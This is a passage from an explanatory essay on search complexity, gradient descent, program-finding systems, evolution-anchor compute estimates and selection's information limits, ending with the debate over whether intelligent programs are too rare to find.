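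The bound is also specific to searching by score, and a problem that is hard to solve that way can be easy by other means. In one of Silva's examples, a program repeatedly doubles a number and subtracts either 0 or 1, and the searcher has to find which it subtracts at each step. With 60 steps, a search by score takes 5.8 × 10¹⁷ tries on average, the same as for the blind lock. But the first number the program outputs encodes all 60 choices in binary, so a searcher who reads it can recover each one with a few arithmetic operations.

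Reading the data like this can't work for every target. Cryptographers widely believe that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to invert. Silva proves that if one-way functions exist, every method that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time fails on almost all of some family of targets, even though a short, fast program exists for each one.

### Recovering programs from their output

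Silva also built OMNIS, a system that looks for a short program that generates a sequence of numbers. It combines search guided by a score with methods that work out part of a program directly. A program counts as a success only if it is shorter than the data it reproduces and predicts terms the system has not seen. OMNIS had ten minutes for each sequence on a single Apple computer.

The system succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, or 61%, but many of the sequences were duplicates. It succeeded on 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences, or 29%. As a control, Silva shuffled the terms of 201 irregular sequences, and the system accepted no program for any of them.

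Among the simplest cellular automata, Rule 30 was the hardest that OMNIS predicted correctly. Each of these automata is a row of cells that are on or off, and a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 30, the middle cell switches on and off chaotically. Given 375 steps of this pattern, OMNIS found a 74.5-bit program that correctly predicted the next 125. Trying every program of that length at a billion per second would take about 850,000 years.

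The difference comes from structure that Silva built into OMNIS, which has several strategies, each suited to a particular kind of program, and instructions that update a whole row of cells at once. Silva also used Rule 30 as one of 14 test cases while developing the system, so some of the search for its program may have happened before the timed run.

These results fit the theory but don't measure the exponential growth in computation. Almost every sequence was either solved well within the limit or ran up against it, as expected if difficulty rises steeply. But this pattern may also reflect the fixed order and deadlines of OMNIS's strategies, and Silva acknowledges that the running times can't show that the required computation doubles with each bit. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped develop and check the proofs, which Silva says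 he then reviewed himself.

### Why gradient descent is different

Imagine a lock with a light beside each switch that shows whether that switch is right. However many switches it has, the lock opens by the second try, because the first one shows exactly which switches to flip. Gradient descent gets a similar kind of feedback. At each step, it calculates for every parameter how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves them all at once:

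new value = old value − step size × slope

The slopes together make up the gradient. A score-only search receives one number for each candidate, while gradient descent also receives a slope for each parameter. It gets the slopes by working backwards through the network's calculations, which takes only about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Silva's bound therefore doesn't cover gradient descent.

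The extra numbers in the gradient explain only a small part of its advantage over blind search. A search that used only the error score could estimate the same slopes by changing one parameter at a time and measuring the error after each change. For Pythia 31M, the small language model whose odds Scherlis and Belrose estimated, this would take about 31 million tests per step. Calculating the gradient takes about as much computation as three tests, so it saves a factor of ten million, or 23 bits. But the estimated odds against drawing the trained model at random were 1.2 billion bits. Nearly all of the saving must come from the structure of the problem itself, in which small changes to the network produce small changes in the error, and following the slopes downhill leads to a useful model.

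Where the error has no slope, the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Similarly, lights on a combination lock wouldn't help the search if they came on only when the whole combination was right. Gradient descent always reduces a smooth error if the slope isn't zero and the step is small enough. But it may not reach the lowest possible error, and a network with a low error on its training examples may still do poorly on new ones.

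Some problems have short solutions but almost no slope to guide a search toward them. Suppose a network sees random settings of 60 switches and has to learn to tell whether an odd number of the switches in a secret group are up. Any two different groups give the same answer for exactly half of all settings, so a guess that is wrong about one switch does no better than a guess that is wrong about 30. Ordinary algebra solves the problem easily, because each example gives an equation and slightly more than 60 examples are usually enough to find the group.

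Whether training will work on a new task is therefore largely an empirical question. The success of language models shows that training can often find small changes that improve text prediction, at least in the networks people have designed for it, but this doesn't establish that the same is true of every ability general intelligence might require.

### How learning turns into saved time

Training also makes later searches faster. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) analyses this for tasks where a checker can recognise a correct answer. A searcher could eventually solve any such task by trying every possible answer, so the benefit of learning is the time it saves.

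One measure of the difficulty of finding a solution is running time divided by probability, the same ratio as Solomonoff's jump size. Dividing by the probability prevents lucky guesses from looking like progress. A searcher who guesses 20 of the blind lock's 60 switches and tries every setting of the other 40 finishes about a million times sooner but succeeds only about one time in a million, so the ratio stays the same.

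Data helps by making the right solution more probable. If training raises its probability from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻³⁰, the search becomes 1,024 times faster. In general,

log₂(speed-up) = bits of information that the data provides about the solution

A hint of a few words in a prompt can reduce the search by as much. Reusing the solutions to earlier problems, as Solomonoff proposed, also provides bits of information that narrow the search.

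The equation is close to a definition, since Achille and Soatto measure information by how much more probable the data makes the solution. They say that it follows from simple algebra. The equation is still useful for showing that a large quantity of data doesn't guarantee a large saving in time, since even a billion examples save none if they have nothing to do with the solution.

They also derive a limit on how much training data can speed up the search. If some process generates both the training data and the new tasks independently, the data can help only by revealing something about that process. The number of bits saved therefore can't exceed the length of the shortest program that describes the process. For a process that takes 20 bits to describe, no amount of data can make the search more than about a million times faster. For a process that takes 1,000 bits, the limit is far above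 the roughly 400 bits that a universe-sized budget can search, so it hardly matters in practice.

The information that one passage of human writing shares with the next seems to have no low limit. Studies of text suggest that it grows roughly as the 0.8th power of the passages' length, so doubling the length multiplies it by about 1.7. Achille and Soatto assume that this growth continues indefinitely, which no finite collection of text can confirm. Their results also describe the saving available in principle, and an actual model may achieve less.

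### Who pays for the information

Counting bits doesn't measure the computation needed to obtain them. A chess endgame table lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left. A short program could generate the whole table from the rules, as with perfect play in Go, but only with an enormous amount of computation. Looking up a position in the finished table takes very little computation.

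Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a framework that separates work-reducing information from acquisition depth. Work-reducing information is anything a system retains that lowers the minimum work needed for a task, all else being equal. Acquisition depth is the minimum work needed to produce a system with the required ability, given only a short input and a particular starting point. An endgame table is valuable work-reducing information because consulting it takes little work, although building it took a lot.

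In one of Sunehag's examples, a very short piece of information saves most of the computation. In a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1, every cell repeatedly adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Following this rule to find one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates. But the answer is just the cell's starting value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to the right, because the contributions from all the cells in between cancel out. A program that uses this shortcut needs only one pass along the row. The program is tiny, but someone had to discover the pattern and prove that it holds.

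Silva's law would account for such a shortcut by its length, while the acquisition depth would measure the work of finding it. This difference matters for any claim that an AI system solved a problem with little work, because much of the work may have taken place earlier, using other people's resources.

Designers do some of the searching in advance when they choose a programming language, a network design or a set of operations, as Wind did by hand for his ARC program. Earlier searches also reduce the work left to do, as when OOPS reused the program it had found for the ones-and-twos tasks. For language models, the largest contribution comes from the people who wrote the training text, which records the results of searches that took generations. Sunehag notes that developers and coding agents made 7.38 billion contributions to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2026, over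 five times as many as a year earlier, and that selected code from such projects is used to train new models.

Even when acquiring structure takes a great deal of computation, the amount per task can be small if many tasks share it. If the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 were divided among a trillion tasks, each task's share would be 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about what a human brain does in half a second by Carlsmith's estimate. If the training served only one task, it would take far more computation than almost any search it made unnecessary.

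### Language models that guide a search for programs

A language model can bring this earlier work into a search by proposing candidates. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, used a model to write short programs, ran and scored them, and put some of the best into the next prompt. One target was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points on a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, with three positions along each, the grid has 6,561 points and therefore 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible sets.

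FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. Its developers reported using on the order of a million samples from a language model. A million blind tries could search a space of only about 20 bits.

The other bits came from several sources. The designers had written the part of the program that built a set point by point, so the model only had to write a rule for which point to add next. The model's training on existing code made sensible rules much more likely than random text. The scores showed which rules were worth developing further. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 successor that used stronger models and could edit much longer programs, needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had used millions, according to its developers. That comparison leaves out the greater computation used to train the stronger models.

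Recent searches have been much larger. Sunehag describes a run that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They produced a proof that, with a smooth external force, a solution in three dimensions can break down in finite time. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

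Sunehag does not say how many candidate proofs the agents tested, but the number of tokens they used gives a rough upper limit. Even if every token had completed a separate candidate, the agents would have tested only about 2³⁷, so they must have used their training and partial results to rule out most possible proofs.

The finished proof can shorten later searches. According to Sunehag, a paper posted the next day used a language model to examine the formal version of the proof and built on it to prove a further result.

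## How much computation evolution used

Natural selection is a search that found human intelligence without a designer or foresight. A computer search that imitated it should therefore succeed too, given the same amount of computation. Forecasters call an estimate of that amount an evolution anchor.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish the argument that engineers could repeat evolution's search from a looser one, which says that if blind evolution found intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. The looser argument doesn't require an estimate of evolution's computation, but it does require some other reason to think engineers would succeed. Repeating evolution's search requires less ingenuity, so that argument depends on how much computation the repeat would take. Both arguments also assume that evolution was likely to produce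 intelligence. Our existence can't establish this, because any observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their world, however unlikely that was.

### From worms to 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the rate at which all the nervous systems alive at any moment compute:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Almost all animals have neurons, so she dates the first neurons to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶.

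The 10²⁵ FLOP/s comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra takes a population of 10²¹, the middle of a range from 10²⁰ to 10²², and assumes that each worm's nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the seven billion people alive when she wrote would together perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms. But Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million, which would have performed less than a thousandth of the worms' total. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode.

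Her figure for a worm may be low. If the worm has 302 neurons, like *C. elegans*, 10,000 FLOP/s is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, while Carlsmith's figure for the human brain is about 12,000 per neuron. Human neurons have many more synapses, which justifies some of the difference. Using the human per-neuron rate for the worms would raise the total to about 3.5 × 10⁴³ FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom's earlier estimate is based on the number of neurons. They assume 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has. This is deliberately high, because most insects are smaller. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals. Cotra's worms have only about 3 × 10²³ neurons in total.

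The estimate of evolution's computation depends far more on the computation per neuron than on the number of neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and one that realistically reproduces its electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. Modelling the neuron's branches separately would multiply the higher figure by 1,000 to 10,000. Treating groups of neurons as units could reduce the lower figure to between one and ten FLOP/s per neuron.

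Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to run at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Over that year, it would use 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. But their inputs give a low end of about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Cotra's estimate is therefore close to the bottom of the range their method supports, and most of the ten orders of magnitude above it reflect uncertainty about how much detail inside a neuron matters.

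By Cotra's figures, the world's animals performed as much computation every 50 seconds as was used to train Grok 4. Ahuja and Schmidt make a similar comparison with GPT-4 in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and find it hard to believe. Taken literally, the comparison suggests that a model trained with as much computation as GPT-4 should achieve only what the world's nematodes do in a second or two. One explanation is that FLOP is a poor measure of what evolution did. Another is that training uses computation far more efficiently than natural selection. In that case, 10⁴¹ FLOP could be a sound upper limit without being a useful estimate of how much a good search needs.

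### Adding a world for the animals to live in

Cotra's estimate covers only neurons, and Sempere objects that the neurons need a world to react to. Ahuja and Schmidt report a fuller version of this objection from Jennifer Lin, who says that repeating evolution would also require a complex environment, a space of possible brain designs as varied as the one evolution explored, and simulated bodies with senses and limbs to connect the brains to the environment.

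Sempere doesn't calculate a new total, but we can calculate one from his two examples. A computer that runs Minecraft at 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s would use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 10¹⁶ seconds. His weather supercomputer would use 6 × 10³² FLOP in the same time, which would add less than one part in a hundred million to Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP.

In these totals, a second of computer time counts as a second in the simulated world. Ahuja and Schmidt give figures for an older atmospheric model that simulated a day in about 25 minutes, using 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is only about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per simulated second, roughly the same rate as Minecraft's.

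The environment adds too little computation to matter in either of Sempere's examples, but neither example includes an environment for 10²¹ animals. The computation needed for that depends on how much of an environment the animals can share. If every worm needed its own world as detailed as Minecraft, the environments would use 5 × 10³² FLOP/s, for a total of 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, which is 50 million times Cotra's figure.

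### Do environments cost more than agents?

Cotra anticipates the objection and argues that environments need not take more computation than the agents in them, so her estimates can leave environments out. A model that learns from text or images needs almost no computation for its environment, and she thinks abstract mathematical worlds could take little computation and still be rich enough to support very intelligent agents. Where agents do need a simulated world, she notes that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves. Agents can also serve as one another's environment, as when copies of a Go program play each other. She calls all this likely rather than certain.

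Cotra's argument works well for large agents. A brain-sized agent running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses 2,000 times as much computation as Minecraft, so giving it its own copy of the game would add only 0.05%. For a worm running at 10,000 FLOP/s, the copy would use 50 million times as much computation as the worm. Worms account for almost all of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor, so her argument applies less well to that estimate than to her others.

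Having the animals share a world would reduce the computation needed. If the environment used as much computation as all the neurons, 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the total would only double. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each square metre would get 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A plot of ten metres by ten would get as much as four copies of Minecraft, which seems enough for the terrain and a few large animals. But each square metre would also contain an average of two million worms, leaving only 10,000 FLOP/s per worm to simulate everything it touches, smells and eats.

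A search for intelligence could presumably leave out most of the worms or simplify their surroundings, but it would then no longer repeat what evolution did. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to identify the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up partly for this reason. The evolution anchor is appealing because the process it describes has already produced intelligence once, and nobody knows whether a reduced version would.

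Researchers do simulate evolution, but on a tiny scale. Mazloumi, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2025) simulated an ecological world of more than 60,000 agents to study how the size of the world and its population affects the behaviours that evolve. Each agent had its own neural network, which changed only through mutation and selection, with no reward to maximise. Cotra's worm population is more than 10¹⁶ times as large as the population in this simulation.

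### Estimates from sunlight and from atoms

Ege Erdil's estimate, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe, starts from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, proportional to the temperature. At three degrees above absolute zero, about the temperature of empty space, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so a year of the Sun's energy could erase at most about 10⁴⁷ bits.

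Erdil then reduces this number in several steps:

| Reason for the reduction | Divides the total by |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not three | 100 |
| One FLOP takes many erasures | 100 to 1,000 |
| Real systems use far more energy than the minimum | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Most of the energy played no part in evolution | 100 to 1,000 |

This leaves between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil chooses 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. The energy is well known, but each of the last three reductions is a guess, and together they could change the answer by a factor of a thousand.

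Ahuja and Schmidt try to replace some of the guesswork with a measured efficiency. They assume that a joule of sunlight produced less computation, on average, than a joule used by a person. This gives upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, based on the whole body's energy use, and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, based on the brain's alone. Both limits are slightly below Cotra's estimate, and Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses are below 10³⁸ FLOP.

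The efficiency alone can't produce limits that low. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. A billion years of sunlight, some 4 × 10³³ joules, would then give 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, over three million times their limit. Their calculation must therefore include other large reductions, presumably for energy that never reached a nervous system, and the result depends on those reductions being accurate. It is still reasonable to doubt that sunlight rules out Cotra's number, because at the brain's efficiency, 10²⁵ FLOP/s takes about 200 gigawatts, less than two millionths of the sunlight.

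The highest estimate comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which argues against counting neurons separately. When a child learns, computation in the brain changes the brain, so it makes sense to count that computation. Evolution changes DNA, and whether a gene spreads depends on everything that happens to its carriers. A stronger heart or a mild winter can matter as much as a clever decision, so on this view a complete count has to include bodies and their surroundings, down to the molecules.

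The essay assumes one FLOP per second for each atom. It takes 10²⁸ atoms in a person and ten billion people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. This gives 10⁴⁴ atoms, and running them for 10¹⁶ seconds takes 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The essay prints 10⁷⁰, but its factors multiply to 10⁶⁰.) A real simulation of molecules would need far more, because it normally advances in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10¹⁵ steps for each simulated second. One FLOP per atom at each step would raise the total to 10⁷⁵ FLOP.

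| What the estimate counts | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One world like Minecraft | 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| One weather supercomputer | 6 × 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10³² |
| All nervous systems | 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ | 10⁴¹ |
| Computation that the Earth's energy could support | 10³⁶ a year × 10⁹ years | 10⁴⁵ |
| A world like Minecraft for every animal | 5 × 10³² × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| All the atoms, at one FLOP per second | 10⁴⁴ × 10¹⁶ | 10⁶⁰ |

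The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. Erdil's is for the computation that natural processes could have performed with the energy available. The molecular estimate is for a digital computer simulating those processes, which can take vastly more computation. A billion years of sunlight could power at most 10⁵⁶ bit erasures, even at the temperature of empty space, so an ordinary computer running on that sunlight could not perform 10⁶⁰ FLOP if each operation erased even one bit.

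The relevant figure depends on the claim. Guaranteeing that a repeat of evolution would work would require copying everything that might have mattered, and only the highest figures come close to covering that. But Shulman and Bostrom make a good case that much of it didn't matter. For example, computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy. The more of their argument one accepts, the closer the total gets to the neurons' share, and it may even fall below that.

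### What a deliberate search could leave out

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and intelligence is only one way to do that. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so an animal that reasons better can still leave fewer descendants. Where predators and disease kill most animals young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of evolutionary selection went into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites, in which both sides keep changing without becoming more intelligent.

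An engineer could select for intelligence directly, arrange tests in order of difficulty so that small improvements always count, and avoid repeating known mistakes. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Luck also affects survival, so the advantage of a slightly better gene becomes apparent only after many animals have lived and died. Cotra notes that artificial tests could be much less noisy, and that natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, which may be far larger than the search required.

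Generations also take a long time. An animal's neurons work throughout its life, mostly to keep it fed and out of danger, and that activity gives selection very little information. Shulman and Bostrom think a good test of an animal's competence could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. A one-day test would be about 7,000 times shorter than the 20 years a person takes to grow up. A worm matures in a few days, so a one-day test would be only a few times shorter, and shorter tests would do little to reduce Cotra's total unless the search also left out most of the worms.

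No one knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude, but they don't claim to have estimated it. Cutting Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP by 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10¹⁶, a thousandth of the computation used to train the image classifier ResNet-152, which is hard to believe. The same cut from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range would leave about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still less than was used to train Grok 4. They conclude that the argument for repeating evolution depends crucially on these savings.

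Another way to lower the figure is to count only the later part of the search. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives three ranges:

| Part of evolution | Generations × individuals | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Recent human history | 1,000 × 10,000 | 10³¹ to 10³⁵ |
| All of human evolution | 100,000 × 1 million | 10³⁵ to 10³⁹ |
| Mammals | 1 million × 1 billion | 10³⁹ to 10⁴³ |

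The low end of each range works out to 10²⁴ FLOP per individual, about what a human brain performs in 32 years at Carlsmith's rate. A search that used only the first of these amounts would need a starting point close to human, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce one.

### How many bits selection can add

Another measure of evolution's search is how much information it put into the genome. Suppose 1 in 1,024 copies of a gene has a helpful variant, and selection spreads the variant until every copy has it. The chance that a randomly chosen copy has the variant rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, a gain of ten bits. In general, a variant that spreads from a share p of the copies to all of them adds log₂(1/p) bits.

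This spread requires other animals to die or fail to breed, and a species can sustain only so many such losses. In a stable population, each couple leaves two surviving offspring on average. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* considers a couple with 16 children, only two of whom reproduce. Reducing 16 to two takes three halvings, so selection supplies at most three bits per generation. For mammals, which have fewer young and often lose them through bad luck, the essay suggests about one bit.

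At one bit per generation, the variant in the example could at best double its share every generation, so it would need ten generations to spread. If 100 such variants had to spread, the one bit per generation would be split among them. At ten bits each, they would need 1,000 bits in total, which would take 1,000 generations.

In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura used the losses that selection imposes to estimate how much genetic information animals had gained since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. His estimate was on the order of 10⁸ bits, or about 0.2 bits per generation, assuming one generation a year.

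In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restates a similar limit that he first published in 1995. He counts the information visible in an animal's traits. For a trait with eight possible values, selection has specified zero bits if the population is spread evenly over them and three bits if every animal has the same value. Worden concludes that this information typically grows by a small fraction of a bit per generation, and that sexual reproduction doesn't lift the limit.

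The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. His model has G genes, each with a good and a bad version, and an animal's fitness is its number of good versions. Parents have twice as many children as the population can hold, and the fitter half survive, so each child faces one bit of selection. The population gains up to about one bit per generation if it reproduces asexually, but an amount proportional to √G if it reproduces sexually.

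In MacKay's model, a sexual population that starts with half of its 10,000 genes good gets nearly all of them right in about 250 generations. It gains 10,000 bits in that time, an average of 40 per generation. An asexual population would need around 10,000 generations to do the same. The sexual population is faster because selection acts on each child separately, and a large population has many children. Sex lets a child combine good versions of genes from both parents, so thousands of genes can improve at the same time. Without sex, two good mutations in different families compete, and one of them is usually lost.

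MacKay's result depends on each gene helping on its own. In terms of the lock with partial feedback, his genes are switches with a coupling width of one, the easiest case for any search that relies on a score. When several genes help only in combination, the gain would be slower, partly because sex can break up good combinations. The one-bit argument fails as a general limit, but √G is the rate selection can achieve under very favourable conditions, and real rates could be anywhere below it.

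*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022) treats the question more generally. It compares the genes selection produces with those that chance alone would produce. If chance makes all four DNA letters equally likely at some position and selection guarantees one of them, selection has added two bits. If selection only raises that letter's probability to a half, it has added about 0.2 bits. The paper proves a limit on how fast this information can build up, which depends on the size of the population and how much fitness varies within it. It also finds that selection adds information, and preserves it against the erosion caused by mutation, most efficiently when it acts weakly on each position.

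### Why so few bits took so much computation

One bit a year for 600 million years is 6 × 10⁸ bits, or 75 megabytes. Dividing Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP by 6 × 10⁸ bits gives more than 10³² FLOP per bit, hundreds of thousands of times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Part of the explanation is that the bits are those gained by one line of descent, while the computation includes every animal alive, nearly all of which belonged to other species. But even within a single species, each bit still takes an enormous amount of computation. In a population of a million people, each performing 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime, one generation takes 10³⁰ FLOP. If selection adds one bit per generation, that bit takes 10³⁰ FLOP. If it adds 40, each takes 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 50 times as much as training Grok 4.

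Evolution needed so much computation because selection discards almost everything that happens in a life. An animal may learn where to find water and how to escape a predator, but it can't pass this knowledge on through its genes. Its genes only become slightly more or less common, depending on how many offspring it leaves. Gradient descent gets far more information from each test, because it computes a slope for every parameter.

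A count of bits also doesn't measure how hard they were to find. Opening a lock with 40 switches reveals 40 bits whether or not the lock gives feedback along the way, but it takes vastly more tries without feedback. We therefore can't infer from the modest number of bits in the genome that evolution's search was easy, or from the vast computation evolution used that it produced much information.

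Together, though, the two measures support Eric Baum's conclusion that evolution can't have worked by brute force. Shulman and Bostrom cite his very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. If each had been a blind guess at a genome, evolution could have searched at most about 133 bits. Kimura's estimate is nearly a million times that. Even Worden's small fraction of a bit per generation, if it were a twentieth, would add up to more than 133 bits within a few thousand generations. Natural selection must have accumulated most of this information in small steps that each helped a little, but that doesn't show how many of the steps towards human intelligence were small, or how much luck the others took.

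## The argument that intelligent programs are too rare to find

In separate 2015 essays, Thore Husfeldt and Vanessa Kosoy argue that intelligent programs are so rare among all possible programs that engineers are unlikely to find one. Since evolution did find human intelligence, both have to explain how. Husfeldt says evolution followed a path that nobody knows how to follow, while Kosoy says it was extraordinarily lucky.

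### A monster nobody can reach

Husfeldt's essay reviews *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Husfeldt accepts many of Bostrom's arguments, including those about how hard such a machine would be to control. His doubt that anyone will ever find the program rests on four premises:

1. A mind is a kind of computation, so some program does everything that Einstein's brain did.
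2. Some other program is far more intelligent than any human brain.
3. Exhaustive search will never reach that program.
4. Evolution followed a path of small improvements to the human brain, but nobody knows how to recognise such a path or follow it efficiently.

He concludes that superintelligence deserves about as much worry as overpopulation on Venus.

Husfeldt grants Bostrom the first premise, which philosophers call functionalism. He supports the second by remarking that it would be smug to think evolution had already built the best possible problem solver in a few million generations. The third premise follows from counting.

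The fourth premise has the least support. Husfeldt says that AI researchers in the 1960s may have believed they were on such a path, but the field has since abandoned it for statistical methods such as machine learning, which he considers an unlikely route. His broader reason is the long record of problems that nobody knows how to solve without exhaustive search. But that record comes from precisely defined problems, and mostly from their hardest cases. Husfeldt admits that he can't define the problem of finding a superintelligence, and that he is betting the future of civilisation on the problem being hard. He therefore accepts that it may be wise to take Bostrom's warning seriously.

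### Does the library have structure?

The mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that exhaustive search is hopeless. But in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015), he points out that this would settle the matter only if the library of programs had no structure for a searcher to use. He compares it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's Library of Mendel, which contains every possible DNA sequence up to some great length. Both libraries contain an enormous number of good volumes, but these make up a vanishingly small fraction of the whole.

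William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, used the small fraction of good volumes to argue that Darwinian evolution is impossible. According to Häggström, Dembski's supposed proof in *No Free Lunch* relies on the unstated assumption that the Library of Mendel is unstructured, so that a sequence one letter away from a working genome would be no more likely to work than a random one. But most children carry new mutations and live, so real genomes aren't like that. Programs have structure too, since a "Hello, world!" program still runs after one letter of its greeting is changed. Häggström argues that if the Library of Turing had no structure, nobody could write useful programs at all.

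Husfeldt avoids Dembski's mistake. Dembski wanted to show that evolution could not have happened, whereas Husfeldt assumes it did and infers that a path exists. He claims that people don't know how to follow one. Pointing out that the library has structure therefore doesn't refute him, and Häggström treats the remaining disagreement as one of intuition. Häggström thinks engineers can imitate natural selection and also use their own intelligence to make larger, deliberate moves. He agrees with Husfeldt that NP-hard problems probably have no fast general solution, but sees no reason why building a superintelligence would require one.

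Programmers' success at writing useful programs is weaker evidence than it may seem that people can find an intelligent one. People usually build programs from parts that they can write and test separately, so they only have to search for one small part at a time. An intelligent program might contain a large part that does nothing useful until all of it is right. Häggström also cites nature's success in producing intelligence, but that is only encouraging if nature was likely to succeed.

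### Why Kosoy thinks design is intractable

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, which Kosoy published under the name Squark, starts from three analogies. First, a fast method for any NP-complete problem would also quickly solve every other problem whose answers are easy to check, and most researchers think no such method exists. An AGI would be a similar "magic wand" because people could give it any problem. Second, Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, considers every program that could have produced the data. Limiting each program to T steps makes the method computable, but it then takes on the order of T × 2ᵀ steps. Third, an intelligent system has to judge how likely unproved mathematical statements are, which also seems related to NP-complete problems.

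Kosoy doesn't claim that intelligence requires solving NP-complete problems quickly, since people presumably can't do that either. Her guess is that a program's intelligence is related to its Levin complexity, Kt, so that very intelligent programs have a high Kt. By the definition of Kt, a design process that is itself a program of l bits must run for at least

2^(Kt − l) steps

to produce such a program. Suppose even the easiest AGI to produce had a Kt of 1,000 bits. A 200-bit design process would then need at least 2⁸⁰⁰ steps, about the square of the number of operations available in the observable universe. A process that began with 950 useful bits might need only 2⁵⁰.

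This is a conjecture based on analogies, as Kosoy acknowledges. It also seems to imply that evolution should have failed, yet evolution produced people on a limited budget. Kosoy answers that evolution's chance of success on any one planet was "insanely low", but that in an infinite universe it succeeds infinitely often, and observers exist only where it succeeded.

### What our existence can tell us

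The bias Kosoy appeals to is an observation selection effect. Suppose the universe contains 10²² planets with life. If evolution produces intelligence on one in ten of them, there are 10²¹ civilisations. If it does so on one in a trillion, there are 10¹⁰. In either case, every civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, and nobody exists on the other planets to observe a failure. We should therefore expect to find that we evolved, whichever rate is correct.

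Philosophers disagree about whether our existence leaves the two possibilities equally likely. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates 1,000. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), each person should reason as if drawn at random from the people who exist, so before learning their room number, they should think heads and tails equally likely. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that one's own existence favours possibilities with more observers, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads.

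Someone who learns they are in one of the first ten rooms gets more evidence for heads, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. With SSA alone, the odds are now 100 to 1 for heads, and adding SIA makes them even.

Applying SSA to the planets leaves easy and hard evolution as likely as before. SIA makes easy evolution 10¹¹ times as likely, because easy evolution produces 10¹¹ times as many civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. SIA would rule out this hypothesis even if all the other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one.

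That would rescue the argument from evolution, but Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. SIA also has the strange consequence that if there is any chance the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, it certainly does. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also ask what the history of life can show someone who accepts only SSA.

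### What the timing of evolution shows

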